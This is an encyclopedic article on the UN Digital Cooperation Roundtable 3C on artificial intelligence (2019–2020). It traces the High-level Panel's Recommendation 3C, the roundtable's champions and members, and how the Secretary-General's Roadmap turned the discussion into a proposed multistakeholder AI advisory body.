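# The UN Digital Cooperation Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence (Roundtable 3C), 2019–2020

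## The recommendation on AI and how the UN followed it up

Roundtable 3C was a group of governments, UN bodies, companies, universities and civil society organisations that met online from December 2019 to advise the United Nations on artificial intelligence. It was named after the recommendation it discussed, number 3C in a report that a UN panel had delivered in June 2019. Its advice went into the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020), in which Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a UN advisory body on AI. The High-level Advisory Body on AI of 2023 traces its origin to that proposal.

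### The Panel and its report

Guterres convened the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the Panel) in July 2018, with Melinda Gates of the Gates Foundation and Jack Ma of Alibaba as co-chairs. Its 20 members sat in their personal capacity. The list in Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* includes Vinton Cerf of Google, the economist Jean Tirole, ministers from Norway, Botswana and the United Arab Emirates, and Edson Prestes, an informatics professor at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil. (Some accounts give 22 members, which would fit if they also count the two heads of the Panel's secretariat, Amandeep Singh Gill and Jovan Kurbalija.)

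The United Nations' *Terms of Reference of the Panel* gave the members nine months to produce "actionable recommendations". It also required them to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect the prerogatives of states, industry and the technical community. These constraints left little room to propose a new regulator, for example.

The Panel met in person in New York, Geneva and Helsinki, visited places including Silicon Valley, China and Kenya, and received over 100 written contributions through an open call. It submitted its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. Nine days later Kurbalija presented it in The Hague at the annual meeting of EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. According to the transcript in EuroDIG's *Digital Cooperation* (2019), he said the Panel had counted more than 40 or 50 digital policy issues and had seen early on that it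 could not treat them all in depth. It decided to concentrate on how governments, companies and others should cooperate, and to discuss individual issues only as far as that question required. This probably largely explains why the AI text is short and firm about principles but contains almost nothing about the mechanisms for applying them.

The report's recommendations fall into five groups:

- an inclusive digital economy and society
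- human and institutional capacity
- human rights and human agency
- trust, security and stability
- global digital cooperation

The Panel put its AI recommendation in the human rights group, next to a review of how human rights law applies to new technologies and a call for social media companies to respond to violations. This suggests that it saw AI mainly as a question of whether people keep control over decisions that affect them. In his summary in The Hague, Kurbalija likewise emphasized that humans must answer for autonomous systems and that such systems must not make life-and-death decisions.

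### What Recommendation 3C asks for

Recommendation 3C is four sentences long and contains about six separate demands. To see what each would involve, suppose a welfare agency buys software that reads claimants' records and stops payments that look improper, and a woman who lives on a disability benefit learns by letter that it has ended.

The Panel wanted developers to design autonomous intelligent systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions. In the benefits case, this duty falls first on the software company, because it is hard to add explanations afterwards to a statistical model that has learned patterns from old cases. The agency can help by refusing to buy a product that lacks them. The Panel did not specify which kind of explanation it meant. A claimant wants to hear something like "you had an undeclared deposit in March", while an engineer wants to know which inputs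 moved the score and by how much. The Panel also set no test of an explanation's accuracy. Software can produce a plausible reason after the fact that does not match the calculation that stopped the payment, and a claimant who appeals against that reason is not challenging the real basis for the decision.

The Panel also said that humans should be accountable for the use of these systems. The word "use" suggests the agency more than the vendor. In practice the agency would need an official who answers for the decisions, records of what the software did, and a working way to reverse it. Choosing the official is the hardest part, because a caseworker who approves two hundred stops a day by clicking a button is responsible for them on paper but has almost no control over them. The Panel did not say whether accountability meant legal liability, discipline at work or just a duty to answer questions,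 nor who would be entitled to ask them.

The demand for audits and certification is the most concrete in 3C, and likely the most expensive. An audit examines a system, often one already in use. In certification, a recognised body states that a product meets a standard. An auditor of the benefits software would need the model, the data and a sample of past decisions. Ideally, caseworkers would redo each of those decisions by hand to see how often benefits were wrongly stopped. A vendor may well refuse access, citing trade secrets, so legislators or procurement officials would have to compel it. The Panel left open whether the schemes would be voluntary, who would pay for them, and what would happen to a system that failed.

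Auditors also have nothing to check against until someone writes the "engineering and ethical standards" that the Panel had in mind. The Panel wanted them developed through "multi-stakeholder and multilateral approaches", two methods that can conflict. Multilateral work is negotiation between governments, while multistakeholder work also includes companies, civil society, academics and technical bodies. 3C does not settle whose view would prevail if engineers and governments disagreed on how many wrongful stops a welfare agency may tolerate. The Panel did not name a venue for the work or say whether the standards would be binding.

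The recommendation then states flatly that "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines." Most readers thought of weapons, as Guterres did when he linked the sentence to his own call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. On that reading, the states that buy and build weapons have to act. But the wording could also cover software that ranks patients for intensive care, or a car that brakes without waiting for the driver, where delegation may save lives. It perhaps does not cover the benefits case, even if the woman cannot pay for her medicine without the money, but the Panel did not say where the limit lies. It also did not define "delegated", so the sentence may not apply to an officer who has ten seconds to approve a target picked by a computer, because the officer has not formally delegated the decision.

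The last sentence calls for more cooperation "to think through" how these standards and principles, such as transparency and non-bias, should work in different social settings. This is a modest request, and the one the UN could most easily carry out, by bringing people together to talk. Non-bias, for example, can be measured in more than one way. Suppose the welfare agency has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older claimants, of whom 200 of the younger and 100 of the older are ineligible. The software catches 80% of ineligible people in both groups and wrongly stops 5% of eligible people in both groups, so by that measure it treats them alike. But among the younger it makes 160 correct stops and 40 wrong ones, so 20% of its stops are mistakes. Among the older it makes 80 correct stops and 45 wrong ones, so 36% are mistakes, nearly twice the rate for the younger. Someone has to decide which of these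 measures counts as bias, and the answer may differ between welfare, hiring and policing.

The Panel also uses different terms for the systems it covers. The demands about explanation and accountability concern "autonomous intelligent systems", audits apply to "AI systems", and the rule on life and death applies to "machines". If the benefits software only recommends stopping benefits and a caseworker makes the decision, the software may not count as autonomous. A strict reader could then conclude that it needs an audit but no explanation. The Panel presumably did not intend this, but a lawyer or a standards committee would have to start with such questions.

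In Recommendation 3C, the Panel gave no institution a task and set no date. In the other two recommendations in the same group, it urged the Secretary-General to start a review and called on social media enterprises to work with governments. Recommendation 3C also opens with "We believe", while five of the report's eleven recommendations, including those on internet access, help desks and digital security, open with "We recommend". This difference in wording matters less, because the recommendation on measuring digital inclusion also begins with "We believe" but lists the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as bodies that should publish the figures. For a panel instructed to be "actionable", 3C was a weak result, and whoever ran the follow-up would first have to work out what it could involve.

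### How people responded in 2019

EuroDIG collected European views on the report until 30 September 2019, as comments on individual paragraphs and as longer submissions. *Main conclusions of EuroDIG's stakeholder consultation* (Carvell, 2019) reports strong general support for the Panel's attention to AI, particularly for its uses in sustainable development, such as in farming and health care. Respondents also liked the idea of global ethical guidelines and of AI that respects privacy and universal rights.

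Respondents objected to the timing because they did not want the UN to pre-empt work under way elsewhere with more detailed proposals. Carvell gave auditing and certification as an example of such proposals. Several submissions pointed to national AI strategies, such as the Dutch and British ones, and to principles under development in the EU, the Council of Europe, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. Respondents asked for more time, and then for an alignment of the principles that these bodies had already agreed. The Europeans therefore backed 3C's values but wanted to postpone the part that would have cost money. They still received 3C more warmly than the Panel's proposed global commitment on digital trust and security, which most European respondents did not support.

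The UN gathered responses from around the world in the same months. Shortly before the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin that November, its follow-up team wrote a summary titled *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, which reports "general agreement" on ethical and human-centred AI. The team described digital security and the design of global digital cooperation, where larger countries were resisting, as politically controversial, but did not include AI.

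Some comments on 3C went well beyond the Panel's text. Respondents warned of "ethics dumping", in which developers export the risks of testing a system to poor countries or marginalised groups. They also complained that the people who shape the debate on regulation come from rich countries with plenty of data, although the Global South has "the most to gain and the most to lose from AI". This complaint is in tension with the European advice to wait for the EU, the OECD and the G7, which are largely the groups of rich countries it was about. On weapons, respondents wanted "some degree of human involvement in the use of force", principles to define that involvement, and safeguards against accidental escalation. A military could meet that standard more easily than the Panel's flat rule against delegation.

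The number of people who commented on AI is unclear. Guterres wrote in the Roadmap that the AI recommendation had "elicited hundreds of responses", but according to the same document, just over 100 entities sent feedback on the whole report. He may have counted individual comments or included meetings.

### From written comments to eight roundtables

Fabrizio Hochschild, the Special Adviser whom Guterres had put in charge of preparing the UN's 75th anniversary, coordinated the follow-up. Two UN documents give different figures for its scale. The autumn 2019 summary reports emails to over 400 stakeholders and written feedback from more than 80. The United Nations Roadmap reports outreach to member states and over 300 entities, with more than 100 replies. The outreach figures could differ because governments were counted differently, and the reply figures because some replies came late. Hochschild's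 team also briefed regional and developing-country groups at the UN, including the African states and the G77, the main developing-country bloc.

Some of those who replied had volunteered to lead or join discussions, and the team drew on them to set up eight roundtables. It chose to hold these virtually some months before the pandemic would have made that necessary. To cover eleven recommendations in eight roundtables, the team combined the two on digital inclusion, the two on human rights and the two on cooperation architecture, and it gave AI a separate roundtable.

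Each roundtable had champions, who coordinated and led the group, and key constituents, who took part without leading. The participant list in the Roadmap shows that the champions included UN agencies in every group as well as national governments, with Microsoft in the group on digital security and the campaign organisation Access Now in the one on human rights. Digital Watch describes the champions as national governments, but governments also appear among the key constituents. The official criteria for champions were experience, earlier engagement with the Panel, and diversity of geography and sector. Key constituents were to come from those who had sent written feedback. The emphasis on earlier engagement and written feedback favoured organisations with staff who follow UN processes from the start.

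Under the plan in the United Nations summary, each recommendation would have a group of three champions, one of them from the UN, and 10 to 20 key constituents from different parts of the world. At their first meetings in December 2019, the groups were to agree on an outcome they could realistically achieve by the 75th session of the General Assembly, which would open in September 2020. They were then to agree on milestones and indicators for the year, and also to identify anyone important who was missing. What they agreed would inform the Secretary-General's Roadmap. The groups could advise but had no authority to adopt a standard or commit a government to anything.

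The final lists did not keep to these numbers. Only two of the eight groups have exactly three champions, and only the help desk group has as few as 20 key constituents. The AI group has six champions, a total that only the digital security group matched.

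## Who took part in the roundtable and what it did

### The six champions

The participant list annexed to the United Nations Roadmap gives these champions for the AI group:

- the government of Finland
- the government of France
- the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI
- UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's initiative on using big data and AI for development and humanitarian work
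- UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture
- the Office of Special Adviser Hochschild, which was running the whole follow-up

A UN note of the group's first session, on 16 December 2019, lists the same champions except UNESCO. The annex, published six months later, lists UNESCO twice, as a champion and as a key constituent. Most likely UNESCO joined as a key constituent and became a champion after December, and nobody deleted the old entry.

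The promotion would have made sense, because UNESCO was already preparing ethical standards of the kind the Panel wanted while the roundtable was considering how to develop them. UNESCO also had a mandate from governments, which the roundtable did not. According to the UN System Chief Executives Board (2020), which brings together the heads of the UN agencies, UNESCO's member states decided in November 2019 that it should support work on a global recommendation on the ethics of AI, for possible adoption in 2021. An expert group appointed by UNESCO's Director-General published a first draft in May 2020.

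France was also working with Canada, a key constituent in the AI group, to set up the Global Partnership on AI, so both countries had a stake in a venue outside the UN. The Roadmap describes the partnership as led by "a coalition of mainly like-minded Member States".

The Future of Life Institute was the only champion that was neither a government nor part of the UN. Its *United Nations* page calls it "the civil society co-champion" of the AI work, which agrees with the annex. The institute also campaigned at the UN on lethal autonomous weapons, so it had a direct interest in the Panel's sentence on life-and-death decisions.

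Hochschild's office was a champion in three of the eight groups, those on AI, digital security and the architecture of digital cooperation. His team had described the last two as politically controversial in its autumn summary. The office may have joined the AI group because it considered AI more sensitive than the summary suggested, or just because Guterres cared about the subject. The office coordinated the follow-up and also helped lead a group whose advice the follow-up was meant to collect, so it is hard to tell how much of the advice came from outside the Secretary-General's staff.

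### The complaint about transparency

Before the AI group first met, the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy, held a main session on the Panel's report in Berlin on 26 November 2019. The Forum's *IGF Main Session on Internet Governance & Digital Cooperation* (2019) records that some participants were concerned about the transparency of the follow-up so far, including the selection of champions and the setting up of the roundtables. Hochschild replied that he was willing to discuss the steps taken and the reasons for them with everyone, and he welcomed involvement by all.

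The answer was friendly, but the session report includes no specific commitment, such as publishing the reasons for each choice. According to the report, Hochschild himself had selected Germany and the United Arab Emirates to lead the follow-up on cooperation architecture. An official from the Emirates and one from Switzerland, which took part in several roundtables, wrote the report. They had no obvious motive to exaggerate the complaint and may have toned it down.

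The complaint was about the follow-up in general, and there is no sign that anyone in Berlin singled out the AI group. The UN later published the names of the participating organisations and its general criteria for champions. It did not explain individual choices, such as why it had asked the Future of Life Institute rather than a human rights organisation to represent civil society in the group's leadership.

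### The key constituents

The annex has 47 entries under key constituents for AI. Without the second UNESCO entry there are 46, which makes 52 participants including the champions. They sort roughly as follows:

| Type | Entries | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | 9 | Brazil, Canada, Ghana, Italy, Malaysia, Republic of Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, Switzerland |
| National regulators | 1 | Data Protection Commission of Ghana |
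| Intergovernmental bodies outside the UN | 3 | Council of Europe, European Union, OECD |
| UN offices and agencies | 9 | Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate, International Telecommunication Union (ITU), Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute, Office for Disarmament Affairs, Office of Legal Affairs (trade law division), Office of the President of the General Assembly, Task Force on Digital Financing, UNESCO, World Intellectual Property Organization |
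| Universities and research institutes | 12 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAIR, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, DATACTIVE, Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, Graduate Institute Geneva, Jozef Stefan Institute, Makerere University, Oxford Internet Institute, Tsinghua University, Wadhwani Institute for AI |
| Companies and trade associations | 6 | ARM, DeepMind, Element AI, GSMA, Microsoft, OpenAI |
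| Scientific and standards bodies | 3 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |
| Other non-profit organisations | 4 | Article 19, Future Society, ICT4Peace Foundation, Partnership on AI |

Some of this sorting is debatable. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a company, and companies had founded the Partnership on AI, which also includes civil society groups.

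Researchers were the largest outside contingent. The Panel member Edson Prestes may have taken part, since he worked at one of the universities, Rio Grande do Sul, but the annex does not name individuals. The group also included the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, DeepMind and OpenAI, which had all declared an interest in the dangers of far more capable AI. Recommendation 3C does not specifically address those dangers.

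Among the largest technology companies, only Microsoft took part under its own name, while Alphabet was represented by its subsidiary DeepMind. Facebook joined four other roundtables and Google joined the one on human rights, but neither is on the AI roundtable's participant list.

The membership was strong on the Panel's demand for standards and certification, since ISO, the IEEE and the ITU all write technical standards. It was weaker on other parts of 3C. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a leading voice on the laws of war, and the World Health Organization, which could have spoken about software that ranks patients, both sat in three other roundtables but not this one. The UN human rights office led the human rights group but is not on the AI list, even though the Panel had put 3C under human rights. The only trade union in the annex is in the group on help desks. Nobody on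 the AI list obviously represented people like the benefits claimant. Article 19 probably came closest, but it specialises in freedom of expression.

### Regions and missing governments

Eleven national governments took part, counting those that were champions. Five are European, three Asian, two from the Americas and one African. None is from the Middle East or among the least developed countries. Some other roundtables included a country that spoke for a bloc of poorer or more vulnerable states, such as Malawi for the least developed countries and Belize for small island states, but the AI roundtable did not.

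In Berlin, Hochschild had called for the inclusion of the Global South to go beyond "tokenism". Of the 38 entries from outside the UN system, nine are clearly from developing countries, if China counts as one. A tenth entry, "CAIR", is probably South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, though a Norwegian centre uses the same initials and the annex expands the name as "Centre for Artificial Research Intelligence", evidently a slip. Either way, the share is about a quarter, which is more than token. But no champion in the AI group came from a developing country, whereas Uganda, Sierra Leone, Mexico and Uruguay all helped to lead other roundtables.

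The governments of the United States, China and India are not on any of the eight participant lists. Russia is on the lists for help desks and digital security but not the one for AI. Britain, Germany and Japan also joined other roundtables but not the one on AI.

Organisations from most of these countries did take part. They included two Chinese research institutions, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy, as well as India's Wadhwani Institute and several American companies and associations. Britain had at least five, among them DeepMind and the chip designer ARM, and Russia had none. The two Chinese institutions have close ties to the state and could have served as an informal channel to the government, but there is no evidence that they did, and they could not have made commitments on its behalf.

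It is unclear why these governments are missing. The UN had contacted its member states about the Panel's report, so they presumably had a chance to come forward. They may not have been interested, or Hochschild's team may not have picked them; the annex does not list who declined. Their absence meant that the group's proposals would reach Guterres without prior support from the two countries with the largest AI industries.

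### What is known of the discussion

The public record covers the roundtable's membership much better than its work. The annex lists organisations without attendance figures, so an entry for OpenAI or Ghana does not prove that anybody from there spoke, or even joined a call. The size of the group also limited what it could do on a call. If each of the 52 participants had spoken for two minutes, one round would have taken about an hour and three quarters. The champions probably did most of the drafting while the others commented, but this is a guess. No record of a session after December 2019 has been found, so how often the group met is unknown.

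One participant, the Swiss technology and peace foundation ICT4Peace, left an account from the period. It published its contributions with its partner organisation, the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology (ZHET). According to the ZHET page, the UN invited ICT4Peace as a key constituent in "3C Artificial Intelligence" and in the roundtables on human rights and digital security, and the annex lists it in all three. The roundtables, according to the same page, were to advise on the "status and feasibility" of the Panel's recommendations, for a Roadmap then due in spring 2020. The page is undated, but it cites a Harvard paper from 2020, so ICT4Peace and ZHET probably wrote it in the first months of that year, after the first session.

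According to the page, Daniel Stauffacher of ICT4Peace wanted discussions of global AI governance to start from the principles that companies, academics, civil society and governments had already published. He pointed to three analyses covering over 80 sets of such principles, and recommended studying cases where the international community had used "Smart Regulations". This fits with what European respondents had asked for in 2019. It is unclear whether he made these remarks in the roundtable or elsewhere.

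The page repeats bolder proposals that ICT4Peace had made in its earlier submission to the Panel. ICT4Peace wanted a UN-level body for technology and AI that would set principles for responsible research, coordinate their implementation and discuss the consequences for peace and security. It also wanted governments to extend their talks on autonomous weapons to cyber weapons, and the Human Rights Council to take up the use of autonomous weapons by police. Finally, it proposed a debate on property rights in the source code of AI software, which bears directly on the audits that the Panel wanted. These proposals are evidence of one member's views, but not of whether it pressed them in the group or how others reacted.

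The champions also had at least one opportunity to report in public. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2020 First Open Consultations and MAG Meeting Day 1* (2020) is a transcript of a meeting in Geneva on 14 January 2020, four weeks after the AI group's first session. The chair, Anriette Esterhuysen, announced an afternoon session at which champions and key constituents from the follow-up could brief the wider internet governance community. The forum organised it with Switzerland, a key constituent in five of the eight roundtables, including the one on AI. People who had complained in Berlin could use the session to question those involved, although by then the UN had chosen the champions and the groups had started work.

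In its parts on AI, the Roadmap does not attribute any ideas to the AI group. It thanks all the roundtables for "invaluable advice", and in the part on cooperation architecture it credits a roundtable with promoting a fundraising strategy for the Internet Governance Forum.

The Future of Life Institute, one of the champions, makes the most specific claim about the outcome. On its page *Global AI governance at the UN*, it says that it and the other five champions together recommended a multistakeholder advisory body on AI, the proposal that Guterres adopted in the Roadmap. The institute took part, so it was in a position to know. However, the page was probably written around 2023, years after the roundtable, since it mentions Britain's AI Safety Summit and treats the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future as still to come. The institute also lobbies the UN, so it has reason to present its role favourably.

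If the institute's account is right, Finland had changed its position somewhat. In comments on the Panel's report, its Ministry for Foreign Affairs had wanted to rely on existing mechanisms and avoid "unnecessary new institutions". It may have decided that this new body was necessary, or that a purely advisory one would do no harm. According to the institute, the recommendation came from the champions alone. It is unknown whether the other 46 participants supported it, or saw it before it went to Guterres.

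## What the Roadmap took up and what it left out

Guterres issued the Roadmap as a report to the General Assembly. The official version, the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), is dated 29 May 2020, less than six months after the AI group's first session, and he launched it at an online event on 11 June. It deals with AI mainly in an assessment of the situation, under two pages long, and in two paragraphs near the end on what he planned to do.

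### Three gaps

The assessment begins with a forecast that AI would add nearly $4 trillion in value to global markets by 2022. It then gives autonomous weapons and deepfakes as examples of danger. Next it turns to what Guterres called "a gap in international coordination, collaboration and governance", which he divided into three challenges.

The first is that developing countries are "largely absent from or not well-represented" in most of the prominent forums on AI, although they could benefit a lot from the technology. An endnote to this point in the United Nations Roadmap describes four existing initiatives:

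- the Global Partnership on AI, which mainly like-minded governments lead
- the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, which supports the efforts of governments
- an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, which sets technical norms
- the Partnership on AI, where the companies that founded it meet civil society groups

Guterres complained about who takes part in their work, not about its quality. He gave UNESCO's work on AI ethics as a better example because he thought it showed how the UN could ensure inclusiveness.

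The second challenge is poor coordination. Guterres counted over 160 sets of AI principles from organisations, countries and international bodies, with "no common platform" to bring them together. He was mostly worried about access for countries and UN agencies outside the existing groupings. An official in a small ministry writing rules for benefits software, for instance, would have to work out alone which of the documents mattered. European respondents in 2019 had wanted someone to align the principles, which is a much bigger job than collecting them in one place. Guterres did not propose to merge them or claim that they contradicted each other.

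Finally, Guterres wrote that public sectors need more expertise to take part in discussions on AI and to oversee its use in their own countries. He also wanted a better understanding of how AI could support the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The ITU's annual AI for Good Global Summit is meant to help with this, but he thought opportunities would be missed without a "broader, more systematic attempt".

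Of these problems, only the lack of expertise relates closely to the case of the woman whose disability benefit was stopped, because a welfare agency with nobody who understands the software cannot question what the vendor tells it. The other two concern who attends meetings and how documents fit together. Defining the problem this way makes a new forum an obvious answer, but not a certification scheme.

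### The proposed advisory body

Guterres wrote that he intended to establish a multistakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation. It would advise him and the wider world on how to make AI "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable" and a force for peace. Its members would be governments, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. The AI roundtable had a similar mix, so the proposed body looks roughly like a permanent version of it. ISO and the OECD also sat in the roundtable, but standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations do not obviously fit any of the five types.

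The body could also be a place to share best practices and exchange views on "standardization and compliance efforts", and help spread the work of UN agencies. It would have to take "existing mandates and institutions" into account, which probably meant that it should not take over UNESCO's work on an ethics recommendation, ISO's technical standards or the talks between governments on autonomous weapons. This limit partly addressed the European worry about duplication.

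Guterres did not specify the body's size, its budget or how he would choose its members. He also did not explain what would happen if the governments and companies on it disagreed about the guidance. He set no date for creating the body, though he planned to appoint a technology envoy in 2021 as a senior adviser and contact point on digital issues.

His choice of verb also left him room. Kurbalija, in *Digital Roadmap*, ranked the commitments that Guterres made in his own name from stronger to weaker:

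1. "I will establish" a coalition on digital inclusion
2. "I intend to appoint" a technology envoy in 2021
3. "I will work with" UN entities to launch a network on digital capacity-building
4. "I intend to establish" the advisory body on AI
5. "I support" measures to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum, and intend to implement them "as appropriate"

A Secretary-General who writes "I intend to establish" instead of "I will establish" can drop the plan without breaking a promise if governments object or nobody pays for it. Kurbalija's ranking does not follow the verbs alone, since he put the envoy above the capacity-building network. He did not explain why, but the envoy had a date, and making one appointment is simpler than launching a network. Guterres also used the strongest wording for something fairly easy, an "informal network" of like-minded participants. He may have been more careful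 about AI because he expected more resistance there.

Some summaries dropped this caution. CADE's *UN Secretary-General to establish AI advisory body* reports the intention correctly in its text, but its title makes the matter sound settled. IISD, a sustainable development institute, wrote that Guterres "plans to establish" the AI body but "will appoint" the envoy, although he had used "intend" for both. The UN's own one-page leaflet, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the body under "the way forward" with the verb "create".

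### Comparison with Recommendation 3C

Guterres put the Panel's AI recommendation in an endnote, nearly word for word, as he did with its other recommendations. In the main text he called the issues it raised "important areas on which to engage". This table compares its demands with the AI parts of the Roadmap:

| Recommendation 3C | AI parts of the Roadmap |
|---|---|
| Systems whose decisions people can explain | No action |
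| Human accountability for the use of systems | No action |
| Audits and certification | The new body could exchange views on compliance |
| Standards from multistakeholder and multilateral work | The new body could exchange views on standardisation |
| No delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines | Endorsed and tied to a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
| More cooperation on applying principles such as transparency and non-bias | Advisory body, with a focus on inclusion, coordination and capacity-building |

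The rule on life-and-death decisions is the only one that Guterres quoted and explicitly backed in the main text. He applied it to weapons, which left out software that ranks patients for intensive care. But he took no new step towards a ban. He noted that governments were already discussing the matter under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the two paragraphs on action do not mention weapons.

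The Roadmap weakened the proposal for audits the most. It offered a meeting where officials from several countries might describe how they audit systems like the benefits software, rather than an auditor to examine that software. The meeting could help a government that wants to start its own audit scheme, but it would not create one or require any vendor to open its software to anyone.

Explainability and accountability could both come under "trustworthy", but Guterres did not define the word. The closest he came to acting on them was in the section on human rights, where he announced that the UN human rights office would develop "system-wide guidance" on due diligence and impact assessments for new technologies. "System-wide" normally refers to the UN system, so a national welfare agency could use the guidance but would not have to follow it.

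The human rights part also covers some of the Panel's concern about bias. Guterres warned there that surveillance technologies may misidentify minority groups and that people may be refused loans because of discrimination. He called on governments to put human rights at the centre of their technology laws. So the Roadmap is somewhat stronger on 3C's principles than its AI parts suggest, though it contains no plan for checking individual systems.

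Guterres added one point that is not in 3C. In the Roadmap's section on digital public goods (software, data and other digital resources that anyone may use), he asked governments, companies and the UN to promote open AI models that respect privacy and do no harm. Open models are easier for outsiders to inspect, so this could have supported the Panel's demand for audits, but he did not make that connection.

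Recommendation 3C does not mention developing countries, except perhaps in the phrase "different social settings", but the first problem the Roadmap lists is their absence from global discussions of AI.

### How far the roundtable caused the change

Guterres wrote that the roundtables' advice "was carefully considered" in preparing the Roadmap's assessments and action points, which include both AI passages. This is weak evidence that the AI group had an effect. He was writing about all eight groups together, and any such report would contain similar thanks. His staff could also have considered the advice carefully and rejected most of it.

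The Future of Life Institute makes a more specific claim, that the six champions recommended the body. It says they had three tasks in mind for it: to build global capacity for developing and using AI, to address the lack of representation in global discussions, and to harness AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. The UN leaflet lists the same tasks in the same words, but the match is little evidence of who came up with them. The institute's page is probably the later of the two, so the institute may have copied the leaflet, or both texts may go back to a paper by the champions. The match does not count against the claim that the champions recommended a body.

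There is also some circumstantial evidence that the roundtable influenced the Roadmap. Every initiative that Guterres named in the AI assessment had a sponsor in the roundtable, whose participants included the OECD, the IEEE, the Partnership on AI, UNESCO and the ITU, as well as France and Canada, which were setting up the Global Partnership on AI. UNESCO, whose work he singled out for praise, was a champion. According to the UN System Chief Executives Board, the chair of a 2020 UN meeting on AI ethics said that UNESCO had been "working closely to ensure synergies" between its own work and the Panel's. The members may have suggested that the Roadmap mention their projects, but these were among the best-known initiatives in the field, and a UN official drafting alone could easily have produced the same list.

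Most of the ideas in the Roadmap's AI parts are older than the roundtable, which is evidence against the group having had a large role. ICT4Peace had already proposed a UN-level body for technology and AI to the Panel, and had asked what the UN could do to provide "algorithmic oversight on ethical grounds", which goes well beyond giving advice. Research centres in Cambridge and Oxford had also sent the Panel a proposal for international AI governance, *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (Kemp, Cihon and colleagues). ICT4Peace and the Cambridge centre later joined the roundtable and may have brought their ideas to it, but Hochschild's team could also have found those ideas in the submissions to the Panel. The written feedback of 2019 already contained the complaint about the Global South and the request not to duplicate other work.

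Governments had other ways to influence the text. The United Nations feedback summary mentions that Hochschild's team was working closely with a Group of Friends on digital technologies, an informal group of states led by Mexico, Singapore and Finland. Finland was also a champion of the AI roundtable and Singapore a key constituent, so an idea in the Roadmap that clearly came from either country did not necessarily come through the roundtable.

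The proposal also resembles what Guterres offered on other subjects. He planned a multistakeholder coalition for digital inclusion, a multistakeholder network for capacity-building, and a multistakeholder high-level body for the Internet Governance Forum. Kurbalija likewise wrote that the gaps Guterres found in AI governance could apply to any other digital policy issue. The Roadmap may have applied a standard remedy to AI.

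There is no sign that the AI roundtable published a final report, which could settle much of this. Two days after the launch, CircleID's *UN Secretary-General's Roadmap on Digital Cooperation* (2020), a commentary on an internet industry website, described "Opinion Papers" from the roundtables as still to come, in time for the General Assembly session that autumn. Germany and the United Arab Emirates, two of the architecture group's three champions, did submit an options paper in August 2020, according to the United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021). The same update mentions consultations on AI and a guide to existing AI strategies, but no paper from the AI champions.

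Probably the idea of a UN body and the complaint about exclusion both predated December 2019, and the champions turned them into a concrete proposal or at least agreed to one that Hochschild's office had drafted. It is much less clear why the proposals on audits were scaled back. The companies in the group had reasons to avoid a UN-backed certification scheme, and the standards bodies may not have wanted a competitor. But European respondents had objected to detailed proposals on audits before the group existed, and no known document shows anyone in the roundtable arguing against them.

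### Reactions in 2020

The AI proposal attracted little attention at first. At the United Nations launch event, heads of state, ministers, diplomats and company executives talked mostly about internet access, skills, human rights and children's safety online. The published summary covers 22 speakers and mentions no comments on the AI body, though it may have left some remarks out. One speaker, Joanna Shields, ran an AI company but spoke about child abuse online. A Chinese representative asked for development to be given priority and for more help for developing countries. This fits the direction Guterres took on AI, although China's government was not in the roundtable.

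The first published commentaries were friendly to the Roadmap as a whole. In *Can the UN Roadmap on Digital Cooperation Improve our Digital Future?*, written for the British policy institute Chatham House, Mandal (2020) welcomed "a change in pace and ambition" and argued that the Partnership on AI and similar alliances lack the UN's legitimacy. Mandal was also encouraged by the number of smaller and developing countries among the champions and key constituents. That was a fair point about the roundtables in general, but it fits the AI group less well, since none of its champions came from a developing country.

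Mandal mainly doubted whether the UN could play a central role in technology governance at all, because democratic and authoritarian governments have "profoundly differing approaches". This is a serious problem for a body meant to advise on trustworthy AI. Its members could easily agree that software should be reliable but disagree about facial recognition in public squares, which one government might regard as ordinary policing and another as a human rights abuse. Guterres offered no procedure for handling such disagreements.

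The commentary on CircleID was less critical of the UN's limits. It conceded that the Roadmap might at first look like a "wishlist" without enforcement powers or funding, but argued that this weakness reflected reality and that small steps work better than a big jump. It also preferred many connected negotiating forums to a single treaty for the whole internet. On this view, a purely advisory AI body is a sensible start. But the commentary judged that the proposed weapons ban was "falling on deaf ears". If so, the one part of 3C that Guterres had fully endorsed was also among the least likely to happen.

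Kurbalija asked whether AI needs governance of its own. He saw a tension between the call for more AI governance in the assessment and the caution about respecting existing institutions in the action points. He linked this caution to a wider move towards applying existing law to AI, such as the rules on liability, data protection and consumer rights, and gave the EU's white paper on AI as an example. In the benefits case, the woman might get further with an ordinary appeal and a data protection complaint than with any new principle for AI. But this works only where such laws exist and are enforced, and many of the countries that Guterres wanted to bring in had weaker protections.

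Hochschild (2020) defended the proposal, mainly on grounds of inclusion, in *Opening Remarks by Mr. Fabrizio Hochschild* at a Tsinghua University forum that December. He said that many existing AI initiatives "lack any representation and engagement from the global south", a stronger claim than Guterres had written. He praised the OECD observatory and the Global Partnership on AI, among others, but thought that only broader participation would produce workable rules, since no single country or company could design them. His office had been one of the champions, so he was defending a proposal he had helped to prepare.

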